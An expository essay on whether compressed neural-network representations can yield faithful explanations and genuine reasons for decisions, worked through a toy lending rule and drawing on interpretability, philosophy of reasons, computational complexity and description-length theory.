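# Can compressed learned representations give reasons for their decisions?

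## What are learned representations, explanations and faithfulness?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose settings are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. Lenders use such models to score applications, hospitals to read scans, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The settings are numbers, sometimes billions of them, and they include no statement of why one applicant gets a loan and another does not. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, try to work that out. The hard question is whether the numbers can yield an explanation that is true to the model and also gives the person affected a reason. In the United States, a creditor that turns down a consumer must list the "principal reasons", and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*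 that those reasons have to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

An imaginary lender with a simple rule illustrates most of the difficulty. The lender approves an application if income is at least 30,000 and either the debt ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments) is at most 0.4 or there are no missed payments. It refuses an applicant with an income of 28,000, a debt ratio of 0.3 and one missed payment. Anyone who can read the rule can see that the lender refused because the income was 2,000 too low. The missed payment made no difference, because the low debt ratio had already satisfied the other half of the rule.

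### How data becomes numbers

Suppose the lender has lost the rule and has only a file of past applications with the decision made on each. It can train a neural network on that file by supervised learning, which uses pairs of inputs and outputs to produce a function that predicts the output for new inputs. The network computes a decision from an application by multiplication and addition, using numbers called parameters, or weights, that start out random. A loss function measures how far the network's decisions are from the recorded ones. The training procedure works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, shifts the parameter slightly that way, and repeats. If training goes well, the network ends up approving and refusing applications as the old rule did.

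A model that learns from examples isn't given the rule, so it may learn something else that happens to fit them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives a hypothetical example in which the only orange objects in a set of training pictures are basketballs. A classifier trained on those pictures could learn to label everything orange a basketball and still score well on any test that used similar pictures.

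When the trained network processes an application, each of its internal units takes on a value, called an activation. Activations vary with the input, while the parameters stay fixed. "Representation" is a broader term for the numbers a trained model uses to encode an input or what it has learned. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, though for models that work on tables of data, the word usually means an input variable such as income.

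One can point to the ones and zeros that make up a text file. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains to a legal audience that it is generally impossible to locate a particular piece of knowledge among a trained model's numbers in the same way. It adds that the people who build the models mostly do not know where the knowledge is either, so this is not a trade secret.

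### What compression keeps

Representations are usually compressed. Compression is lossless if someone can recover the original exactly, and lossy otherwise. In the case of the refused applicant, if every income in the file is a round number of thousands, writing 28 for 28,000 loses nothing. A more drastic code records only whether income is at least 30,000, whether the debt ratio is at most 0.4, and whether the record is free of missed payments. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the applicant becomes 0, 1, 0. This code is lossy, since someone with an income of 12,000 could have the same one, but it still fixes the decision and shows which conditions failed. A single bit for "refuse" keeps the decision but not the grounds for it, since a person with an income of 50,000, a debt ratio of 0.6 and two missed payments gets the same bit.

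This matters because there is a respectable theory on which the single bit is the better code. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, treat the training of large language models (LLMs, which learn to predict text) as lossy compression, much as an MP3 file drops the frequencies that people cannot hear. Write X for the input, Z for its representation and Y for what the model has to predict. The best representation is then the one that minimises

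$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and β sets how much prediction is worth. The single bit predicts the loan decision as well as the three answers do, and it keeps less of the application. So it wins.

Real models do move in that direction during training. In OLMo2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, Conklin and colleagues found that information about the output rose first, then information about the input fell. The one-billion-parameter version did not reach the second phase. Across 47 open models, those closer to the theoretical optimum tended to score higher on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. The estimates use samples of web text and short contexts, so they are better for comparing models than as absolute measurements.

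The loss is also very uneven. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short snippet of its opening. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. Some training text can be recovered from the parameters almost intact, while much of the rest survives only as general patterns, if at all.

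One theorem seems to contradict this whole picture. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the standard kind of language model, two different prompts almost surely give different final activations. The distance between the two activations is a very smooth function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set, and this one is nonzero for some parameters. Random starting values therefore miss the thin set with probability one, and gradient steps cannot push them into it. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two words identical encodings. The team also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding a collision, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from its activations. It goes through the text position by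 position, trying candidate words until one reproduces the observed activation.

Representations can be both lossy and lossless because the two groups measure different things. Nikolaou and colleagues count any difference between activations, however small. Conklin and colleagues sort activations softly by direction, so fine differences are lost. The theorem also concerns only the prompt that a model is processing, and does not imply that the parameters preserve the training data. Its use for explanation is limited because recovering the prompt gives back what the user typed but does not show which words mattered.

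### Faithful and plausible

Suppose a clerk says the application was refused because of the missed payment. The applicant would probably believe this, since lenders are known to dislike missed payments. But it is false, because the rule would still refuse if the missed payment were removed from the record. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is true, and faithful if it is true to how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a standard reference on the distinction, discusses the danger of a judge seeing a model's forecast of reoffending along with an explanation, and taking the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

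People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if they understood the model well enough to check an explanation, they would not have needed one. Measuring whether explanations help people do their work does not show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights meaningful words, and would perform better, even though the highlights never reflect how the model decided.

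According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, which is a more promising test. An observer told that the income was too low will correctly expect approval at 31,000, while one told about the missed payment will wrongly expect approval with a clean record. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) contains a stricter version for explanations that score parts of the input. The scores must predict, within a set tolerance, the effects of interventions, which are changes made to an input or an internal value to see how the output changes. The interventions must also be of a kind that training prepared the model for. Otherwise, the test may only show how the model behaves on mangled inputs that it would never receive in use.

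Even careful tests can give conflicting results, as the loan rule shows. If the applicant's debt ratio rises to 0.5, the application fails on both halves of the rule. Two of the tests that Shanklin and colleagues compare then give different results for the explanation "income below 30,000". The sufficiency test keeps only the cited part of the input and checks that the output stays the same. The explanation passes, because the lender still refuses when the low income is kept and everything else is made harmless. The comprehensiveness test removes the cited part and checks that the output changes. The explanation fails, because when only the income is made harmless, the lender still refuses because of the debt ratio and the missed payment together. Both tests work as intended, but they set different requirements for explaining a refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that someone has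 to justify the choice between such tests for each use. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged the field to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short of the full model leaves something out.

### Explaining afterwards or building it in

There are two established ways to seek faithful explanations. One is to compute a post-hoc explanation for a model that was trained without regard to being explained. A common method measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input, and ranks the parts by that response. The other is to use an intrinsically interpretable model, such as a small decision tree or the lender's written rule, whose explanation is part of how it computes the output.

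Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe the intrinsic and post-hoc approaches as paradigms with incompatible beliefs. Intrinsic researchers believe that only models designed for explanation can be explained, and that such models need not perform worse. Post-hoc researchers believe that explaining a black box (a model whose workings people cannot follow) is difficult but possible, and that black boxes will suit a wider range of tasks. Post-hoc explanation is also convenient. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that explaining a finished model does not affect its performance and fits the way banks already audit models, which is after building them.

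Lipton complained that authors use the word "interpretable" as if everyone agreed on its meaning, when it covers several separate properties. A person might be able to work through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time. Each input and parameter might have an intuitive meaning. Or the training procedure might be understood well enough to prove that it settles on one solution. A linear model with thousands of inputs can have the last property without the others, so Lipton rejects the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Even a readable parameter can mislead. For example, the parameter linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has data on old age or weak immunity.

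The best-known disappointment among intrinsic explanations is attention, a mechanism that gives each word of a text a weight before the network combines them. Researchers took these weights to show which words mattered. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this on several language tasks. In a hostile film review, the network gave the highest weight to "waste", which seems a sensible reason for a negative verdict, but the prediction stayed the same when Jain and Wallace constructed different weights that emphasized "was". Across their datasets, the weights agreed only loosely with other measures of a word's importance, with average rank correlations below 0.5. For a simpler network that averages the words, most of the correlations were above 0.6.

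Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the parameters that compute them, so the trained model would not have produced the alternative weights. The objection is fair, though Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models that mimicked the original's predictions with different attention weights. Madsen and colleagues see a more basic problem: earlier layers have already mixed the words together by the time the weights apply, so a high weight at one position need not mean that the word there was important. They see a similar flaw in neural module networks, which answer a question by chaining named steps such as "filter" and "find". The chain is readable, but each step is a black box that may not do what its name suggests. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin,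 Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies networks for graph data that are supposed to explain themselves. These networks can give explanations unrelated to how they reach their answers, and most measures of faithfulness can miss this.

Post-hoc methods have hardly done better. Madsen and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers propose a method and others debunk it, and in 2024 they concluded that the field should look beyond both paradigms. That conclusion seems too harsh on intrinsic methods. Attention and module networks failed because only part of the model was readable. Their failure does not count against a model that is readable from end to end, like the lender's rule, and Madsen and colleagues accept simple regressions as intrinsically interpretable. The failures do support Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 warning that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing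 as any other.

### The loan rule inside a network

Finally, suppose a network has learned the lender's behaviour perfectly. It turns each application into three activations, A, B and C, and approves if A + C is at least 3. Training would produce these activations as numbers without labels. Someone who already knew the rule could work out that each activation adds two of the earlier yes-or-no answers. A adds the answers for income and debt ratio, B adds those for debt ratio and missed payments, and C adds those for income and missed payments.

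| Application | A | B | C | A + C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| Income raised to 31,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Approve |
| Missed payment removed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Refuse |

The network agrees with the written rule on every possible application, yet no activation stands for income, and the condition "at least 30,000" is not represented separately anywhere. Real networks are far more complicated and can even represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. But three activations are enough to distinguish three questions that are easily confused.

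One question is whether the representation still contains the information. It no longer contains the exact income of 28,000, but it does contain whether income reached 30,000. Another question is whether anyone can read that information out. Here they can, because half of A + C − B gives the answer, 0 for the refused applicant and 1 once the income rises. But B plays no part in the decision, so being able to read the information out does not by itself show what the network used.

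These explanations may not all amount to reasons. "A + C came to 1, and approval takes 3" is a faithful account of the refusal, but it is useless to the applicant, who could check, dispute or act on "Your income was below 30,000". It is less clear whether the missed payment was a reason. Removing it raises the score from 1 to 2, so it did count against the applicant inside this network, but the application would still have been refused without it.

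## What would count as a model's reason for a decision?

Whether the missed payment was a reason for the refusal depends on what a reason is. The word can refer to a cause, meaning whatever brought the decision about. It can also refer to a motivating reason, a consideration that the decision-maker took to count for or against the decision. Or it can refer to a justifying reason, a fact that really does count for or against it. (Philosophers usually call this a normative reason.)

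Suppose a human loan officer applies the lender's rule by hand. An applicant has an income of 38,000 and a debt ratio of 0.3, but a typing error has turned the income into 28,000, and the officer refuses. The typing error caused the refusal, but her motivating reason was that the income was below 30,000. That was false, so it could not justify the refusal, and the real facts favoured approval. Another officer might refuse an applicant because she dislikes his accent, when his income really is 28,000. If the rule is sound, his low income justifies the refusal, but it played no part in her decision.

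The dispute is about whether a model can have motivating reasons. A trained network's outputs have causes, such as its parameters and the file of past decisions. Justifying reasons are not in dispute either, since they are facts about applicants and lending that hold regardless of who or what makes the decision.

### The argument from responsibility

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explanations should give a system's motivating reasons. They worry that when a fully automated system wrongs someone, there may be nobody to blame, because nobody could have foreseen the fault. They often recommend having a person make the final decision after seeing the system's recommendation. But people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Someone who flicks a switch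 to turn on a light, and unknowingly electrocutes a neighbour, is responsible for flicking the switch but not directly for the electrocution.

Their main example is Herbert, a human resources manager who is filling a management post with the help of an accredited system. He counts April, a Black woman, among the three best applicants on good but not conclusive grounds: she has more relevant experience than most, great grades from Yale, a foreign language and work experience abroad. The system ranks her in the top ten but not the top three. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected a pattern that Herbert missed, that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Because the ranking looks the same in both cases, Herbert can't tell without an explanation whether following the recommendation would wrong April or ignoring it would harm the company,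 so his choice is arbitrary.

Baum and colleagues argue that even rare disagreements matter, because the system can improve Herbert's decisions only by disagreeing with him. It would be pointless if he could use it responsibly only when they agreed. A stronger objection is that Herbert could rely on either himself or the system, depending on which has the better track record. Baum and colleagues concede that this sometimes works, but it's hard to establish who is good at finding the best applicant. Lenders are in a somewhat better position because they learn which borrowers default, though they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

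To settle the disagreement, Herbert has to find out whether he and the system differ about the facts or about how the facts bear on the decision. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. For the system, the bribe cancels the credit for the Yale degree and also counts against April as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who is unscrupulous, agrees that it cancels the credit, but he also counts it in April's favor because he would like to hire someone from a rich, well-connected family. A counterfactual explanation, such as "without the bribe, the system would have recommended April", does not tell him which of these roles the bribe played. Baum and colleagues want an explanation that gives the most relevant considerations with their roles and strengths. In the loan rule, a low debt ratio cancels a missed payment in the same way that the bribe cancels the credit for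 the degree.

They attribute reasons to systems in a deliberately minimal sense. A system's motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining its output, and the system needs no awareness to have one. They insist that an explanation cite information that actually contributed to the output, but they would also accept explanations drawn from a simpler model that gives roughly the same recommendations on similar inputs.

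These two positions can conflict, as the loan example shows. A clerk who follows the lender's written rule can stop at the income test and never look at the missed payment, but in the loan network the missed payment lowers the score. If a reason is information that contributed to the decision, the missed payment was a reason for the network's decision but not for the clerk's. Since the clerk and the network always reach the same decision, no explanation based only on matching outputs could reveal this difference.

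### Beliefs and aims

This difference would not matter to Zerilli (2022), whose *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Taking this stance means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by tracing its code. Zerilli argues that an explanation in these terms is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided that it is brief and predicts the system's outputs well. It need not mirror the system's internal calculation. People already accept explanations of this kind for one another's decisions, such as councillors' votes to limit building heights, without examining anyone's brain.

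For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. The wolves in the training pictures generally had snow behind them, and a post-hoc method showed that the classifier was relying on the snow. Zerilli describes this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. The explanation is short and predictive, and anyone who knows what a wolf is can see that snow is a bad reason for calling an animal one.

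The weakness of this account is that an explanation can predict well but name the wrong thing. Zerilli considers a model of reoffending that uses criminal history and age, which both correlate with race, but not race itself. He holds that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. That may be right for an auditor looking for discrimination, but not for the prisoner, who needs to know which entries in the record to dispute. An intervention would expose the error, since changing the prisoner's recorded race while leaving history and age alone would not change the score.

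In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) rejects the views of Zerilli and of Baum and colleagues. Some philosophers understand an agent's reasons in terms of its causal states or dispositions. Graff objects that it is unclear how such states in a black-box model could amount to treating something as counting in favour of a decision. Other philosophers hold that a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. On this view, the explainer must be able to say why the decision-maker thought the ground for the decision was a good one, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions. Graff would rather call the results causal explanations, because talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and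 rely on the systems too heavily.

In the loan case, for example, a loan officer asked why low income counts against an applicant can answer that people on low incomes have less to spare for repayments and that the lender wants its money back. The only true answer for the network is that parameters that penalised low income better matched the file of past decisions. That answer gives a cause of the refusal but doesn't show why refusing would seem like a good decision to anyone.

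Still, the responsibility argument doesn't require the system to have an attitude to the facts it uses, though its wording suggests otherwise. Herbert's problem is that he doesn't know which facts about April affected her ranking, or how, and a causal explanation in terms of those facts would help him. It could also separate the two roles of the bribe. If the bribe still lowers the ranking after someone deletes the Yale degree from the application, it counts against April in its own right.

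Zerilli uses "beliefs" as a label for whatever role the learned patterns play in predicting the output, and concedes that the aims of such a model are rather trivial. Explanations that don't mention beliefs would work as well if they were as brief and predictive. Graff's objection therefore counts more against Zerilli's vocabulary than against the practical proposals. But it does weaken Zerilli's argument that explanations good enough for human decisions should normally be good enough for automated ones, because that argument assumes that a stated reason has the same function in both cases.

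### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2023), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, gives a further ground for doubting that assumption. According to Peters, giving a reason often prompts people to regulate their later thoughts and actions to fit it, so even a reason that misdescribes a past decision can become a reliable guide to later ones. In one experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly gave them the picture they had not chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. Most didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. In a follow-up, participants who chose again kept picking the face they had defended.

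An officer who tells an applicant "your income was below 30,000" is under some pressure to approve the next similar applicant who earns 31,000, because people would otherwise criticise her for inconsistency. Printing the same sentence beside a network's output doesn't change the network, so someone who hears it as a commitment may be misled. The lender could promise to honour the stated ground, but it would then have to find out whether the network's decisions would be consistent with that promise. Peters claims only that the pressure to be consistent sometimes makes human decisions more transparent. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) later argued that explainable AI can provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs. This is compatible with the earlier claim because a justification need not bind anyone's future conduct.

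A system's explanation can also have nothing to back it up. Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, distinguishes knowing how to do something from having knowledge with a rationale. The idea of knowing how comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who pointed out that a witty person can make good jokes without being able to give a recipe for them. Researchers who tried to build AI from experts' rules in the 1970s found that the experts often couldn't state any. Performance is usually enough to show that someone knows how. Knowledge with a rationale rests on a theory that explains why a pattern holds and where it stops. Ancient peoples had countless observations to support the law that day and night alternate within 24 hours. The law fails near the poles at some times of year, and astronomy explains both the pattern and the exception.

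Gillies concludes that deep networks produce know-how but, in general, not knowledge with a rationale. The loan network, for example, sorts applications as the lender did, but nothing in it explains why low income should matter or when it would stop mattering. Zerilli discusses a medical case that shows why this is dangerous. A model might learn that pneumonia patients with asthma recover better than others. They probably do so because doctors treat them more aggressively. "The patient has asthma" could then be a faithful account of why the model gave a low risk score. But if a hospital gave asthmatics less urgent care because of that score, it would take away the treatment that made the score low.

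### Sufficient reasons

Logic offers a notion of a reason that involves no beliefs, aims or commitments. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, treat a model M as a function that takes yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output. Let x be an application and S a set of its inputs. The values of x on S are a sufficient reason for the decision if

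$$M(y) = M(x) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S.$$

In words, those values force the output whatever the other inputs are. The whole application is always a sufficient reason, so the small ones are the interesting cases. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any of its values would stop it from forcing the output. It is minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer values. Some writers reserve the term "sufficient reason" for minimal ones.

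The refused applicant's three answers were 0 for income, 1 for debt ratio and 0 for missed payments. With income fixed at 0, the lender refuses under all four combinations of the other two answers, so the income of 28,000 is enough by itself to force the refusal. The debt ratio and the missed payment are not enough even together, because the lender would approve the same record with a higher income. So on this definition, the missed payment was not part of the minimal reason. This is true of both the written rule and the network, because the definition depends only on inputs and outputs.

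If the debt ratio is 0.5, there are two minimal sufficient reasons: the low income, and the high debt ratio together with the missed payment. The low income is the minimum reason because it involves one value instead of two. But a refusal letter that gave only the minimum reason would leave the applicant badly informed, because they would be refused again even if they raised their income to 31,000.

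### The cost of finding them

Checking four combinations is easy, but with 50 yes-or-no inputs, fixing one leaves 2⁴⁹ combinations, or about 563 trillion. Whether there is a shortcut depends on the kind of model. Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees (as part of a slightly broader class of diagrams), perceptrons and multilayer networks. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model and input.

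| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these values force the output? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would changing at most k values change the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| With some values fixed, how many combinations of the rest lead to approval? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

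For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample, but there may be no quick way to show that none exists. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems involve a search inside a search, in this case for a small set of values and then for a combination that rules it out. Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

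The loan network shows how the perceptron's shortcut works. Its score A + C equals twice the income answer plus the other two answers, so the network behaves exactly like a perceptron. We can find the smallest reason for a refusal by ranking the applicant's answers by how strongly they push the score towards refusal, then fixing them in that order until the refusal is guaranteed. Income comes first. With income at 0, the other answers can add at most 2, which is less than the 3 needed for approval. This one sum makes it unnecessary to check each combination of the other answers, and the method would work just as well for 50 inputs. No such shortcut is known for multilayer networks in general, because they can compute anything a logical circuit can, so questions about them can be as hard as questions about circuits.

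Finding a minimum reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which is more surprising because people usually think of trees as the most readable models. A minimal reason is much easier to find. One can start with the whole application, try dropping each value in turn, and leave it out if the remaining values still force the output. Each check is fast on a tree, and there is only one per input. On a multilayer network, each check may be hard.

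*Even-if Explanations* (2024) reports a similar split for statements such as "the lender would have refused you even if you had never missed a payment". Finding the largest change that leaves the decision the same is easier for perceptrons and decision diagrams than for multilayer networks. Barceló and colleagues proved, under a standard kind of assumption about complexity classes, that finding the smallest change that flips the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, when numerical precision is limited.

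These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. A quick computation also doesn't guarantee a readable answer, since the smallest sufficient reason in a large perceptron could contain hundreds of values. Barceló and colleagues say they were testing whether a formal measure agrees with common beliefs about interpretability, not defining the concept. Still, the results give a lender some grounds for preferring a simple model, because the lender can then check a stated reason against every possible application.

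### Forcing a decision and justifying it

Sufficient reasons have no strengths, so they can't show that the missed payment counted slightly against the applicant inside the network. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) propose a formal notion of reasons with strengths. They record a unit's activation on each input in a sample and calculate how much those activations, taken as evidence, would raise or lower the odds of a claim such as "the image shows a 3". In a network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, the network's answer then changed every time. Steering it to a chosen digit worked only about 60% of the time for seven of the ten.

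However, these are reasons for believing something, and a reason to believe that the lender used to refuse such people is not yet a reason to refuse them. Sufficient reasons have the same limitation. If a lender refused everyone born on a Tuesday, a Tuesday birth would be a logically valid minimum sufficient reason for refusal, but it wouldn't justify the refusal. Whether an income below 30,000 justifies a refusal depends on whether such borrowers default more often, whether 30,000 is a sensible cutoff, and whether it is fair to have one. The network's parameters don't settle any of this. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) point out that people ask why an outcome is right as well as how the system produced it, and that an answer has to refer to the system's goals and principles.

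Babic, Cohen and Savulescu conclude in *AI & Society* that people can trust a model that is justifiable even if nobody can explain it. That may be true of trust in a model as a whole, but justifying an individual decision requires a faithful explanation of it. For example, evidence that people on low incomes default more often doesn't justify refusing someone a loan because of their accent. To justify a refusal on the basis of income, the lender has to show that income decided it and then defend the use of income.

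## Does compression rule out a faithful explanation in principle?

A lender can justify refusing a loan only if it knows what the refusal was based on. Compression seems to threaten that knowledge, because if a model has discarded the grounds for its decisions, no later analysis of what remains can recover them. But a well-developed theory holds that compression and explanation go together, since the shortest description of a dataset often contains the rule behind it.

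### A rule and its exceptions

The theory's name is minimum description length (MDL). Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. One line of code can print a string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 over and over. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the string. In the simplest version of MDL, the two-part code, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

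$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write down the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number it takes to write down the data for someone who already has the hypothesis. The second part is short when the hypothesis fits well, because it only has to correct the errors.

Suppose the lender wants to send a colleague its decisions on 1,000 past applications, of which it refused 400. The colleague already has the applications. Here are four possible messages, with approximate lengths in bits.

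| Message | Rule | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision separately | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Approve everyone", plus a list of the 400 refusals | 5 | 966 | 971 |
| The lender's rule, plus a list of 10 exceptions | 60 | 78 | 138 |
| The lender's rule with ten special clauses added | 260 | 0 | 260 |

It takes 78 bits to pick out one of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 applications out of 1,000. Stating that there are 10 exceptions takes a few more bits. The shortest message is also the one whose first part a reader would call the explanation. The last message fits the file perfectly, but its ten extra clauses take more bits than the errors they remove, and they would probably be useless for new applications.

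The same code can explain a network instead of the lender if the network's decisions replace the recorded ones. The exceptions are then the applications on which the stated rule and the network disagree, so the length of the second part measures how unfaithful the rule is to the network's outputs. The length of the first part depends on the language in which the rule is written. Sixty bits is plausible in a language designed for loan rules, but the same rule could take many more bits in another, and Grünwald warns that this can make the results arbitrary.

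*Seqret* (2025), a method for finding rules in sequences of events, uses a two-part code because its users want the rules themselves. Other codes compress just as well without producing a rule. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies one of these, the prequential code, in which the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. The sender transmits the decisions in batches and encodes each batch using the predictions of a network trained on the earlier ones, so better predictions make the messages shorter. At the end, the receiver can rebuild the trained network even though the sender transmitted none of its parameters.

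Yang and colleagues compare the length of this message with its length if both sides had started with the final network. The difference measures how much the network had to learn. On two standard image datasets, its correlation with the gap between the network's performance on training data and on new data was above 0.9. This is good evidence that networks that compress their training data well have found real regularities. But the message contains nothing an applicant could read, so short codes help with explanation only if people can understand the language of the hypothesis.

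### When one bit is enough

The case against compression comes from the information bottleneck, the theory mentioned earlier on which a single bit is the best code for a loan application. Its formula subtracts 1 from a representation's score for each bit it keeps about the input and adds β for each bit it keeps about the label (the output to predict). Suppose the eight possible combinations of answers about income, debt ratio and missed payments are equally common, and the lender approves three of them. The decision then carries 0.95 bits of information. The three answers together contain 3 bits about the application and 0.95 about the decision, while a single bit for "approve" or "refuse" contains 0.95 about each. The single bit therefore scores about 2.05 higher whatever the value of β, though it leaves out the grounds for the decision.

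Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, identified three problems that arise whenever the input fully determines the label, as in many classification tasks. First, varying β produces only two representations instead of the intended range from coarse to fine. When β is below 1, the best representation keeps nothing, and when it is above 1, the best representation is equivalent to a copy of the label. Second, every level of compression has trivial optimal solutions, such as a code that gives the label half the time and is otherwise blank. Third, there is no trade-off between prediction and compression across the layers of an accurate classifier, because every layer contains all the information about the label.

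Tracey illustrated the second problem more plainly in R&D World's *Information Theory Holds Surprises for Machine Learning* (2019), saying that by this measure, grouping martini glasses with Labradors is as good as grouping them with champagne flutes. Kolchinsky added that the usual trade-off still holds for noisier tasks, such as predicting the weather. Repayment is noisy too, because an application doesn't determine who will default. Even so, if prediction matters enough, the ideal representation keeps only each applicant's probability of default, not the grounds for it. Two people with a 12% risk would have the same code, even if one had a low income and the other had missed payments.

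This would be a serious obstacle if there were only the final representation to explain, but there is also the encoder, the part of the network that turns the application into that one bit. The bottleneck measure ignores how the encoder does this. Yang and colleagues describe a result by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, who constructed an encoder that memorises its training labels and still looks highly compressed by this measure. The lender's bit could likewise come from a 60-bit rule or from a table of 1,000 memorised decisions. The measure gives both the same score, even though the table has a much longer description length. A newer version of the theory adds a term for how much the encoder depends on the training data, and Yang and colleagues prove that this term can't exceed the description length of the parameters.

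The grounds for a decision can therefore be missing from the final bit but present in the application and the parameters together. Anyone who has both can rerun the network with an income of 31,000 and see whether the decision changes. Ordinary training also doesn't penalise a network for keeping information about its input, and Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that trained networks usually keep more than the label requires.

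### The shortest program

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to argue for a limit that applies to the whole model, including the encoder. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, and no program can calculate K(f) for every f.

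Rao treats a model as a function f and an explanation as another function g, which takes the same inputs and approximates the model's outputs. An explanation counts as interpretable if K(g) is at most some threshold k, which stands for what a person can grasp. The complexity gap theorem then states that if

$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

for a constant c that depends only on the computer, g must differ from f on at least one input. The proof is short. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, and the short program for g would also compute f. Then K(f) would be no greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

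The theorem is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definition of K. It compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model, which may be far shorter than the network itself. The earlier loan network and the written rule compute the same function, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity, and the rule predicts the network without error. This would still be true if the network had a billion parameters.

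Real networks show evidence of this kind of slack. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compressed the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, by methods such as storing each parameter with less precision. They compared each model's compressibility with an estimate of its complexity, based on how much its parameters can vary before its performance changes. Models that were simpler by this estimate tended to be more compressible. The work builds on a long-standing finding that a network's effective number of dimensions is usually much smaller than its number of parameters.

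Even so, a large language model is probably far too complex for a short, exact explanation. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost all of a 304-page novel, so any program that matches it on every prompt must contain that text in some form. Rao's theorem rules out a one-page explanation that gets everything about such a model right.

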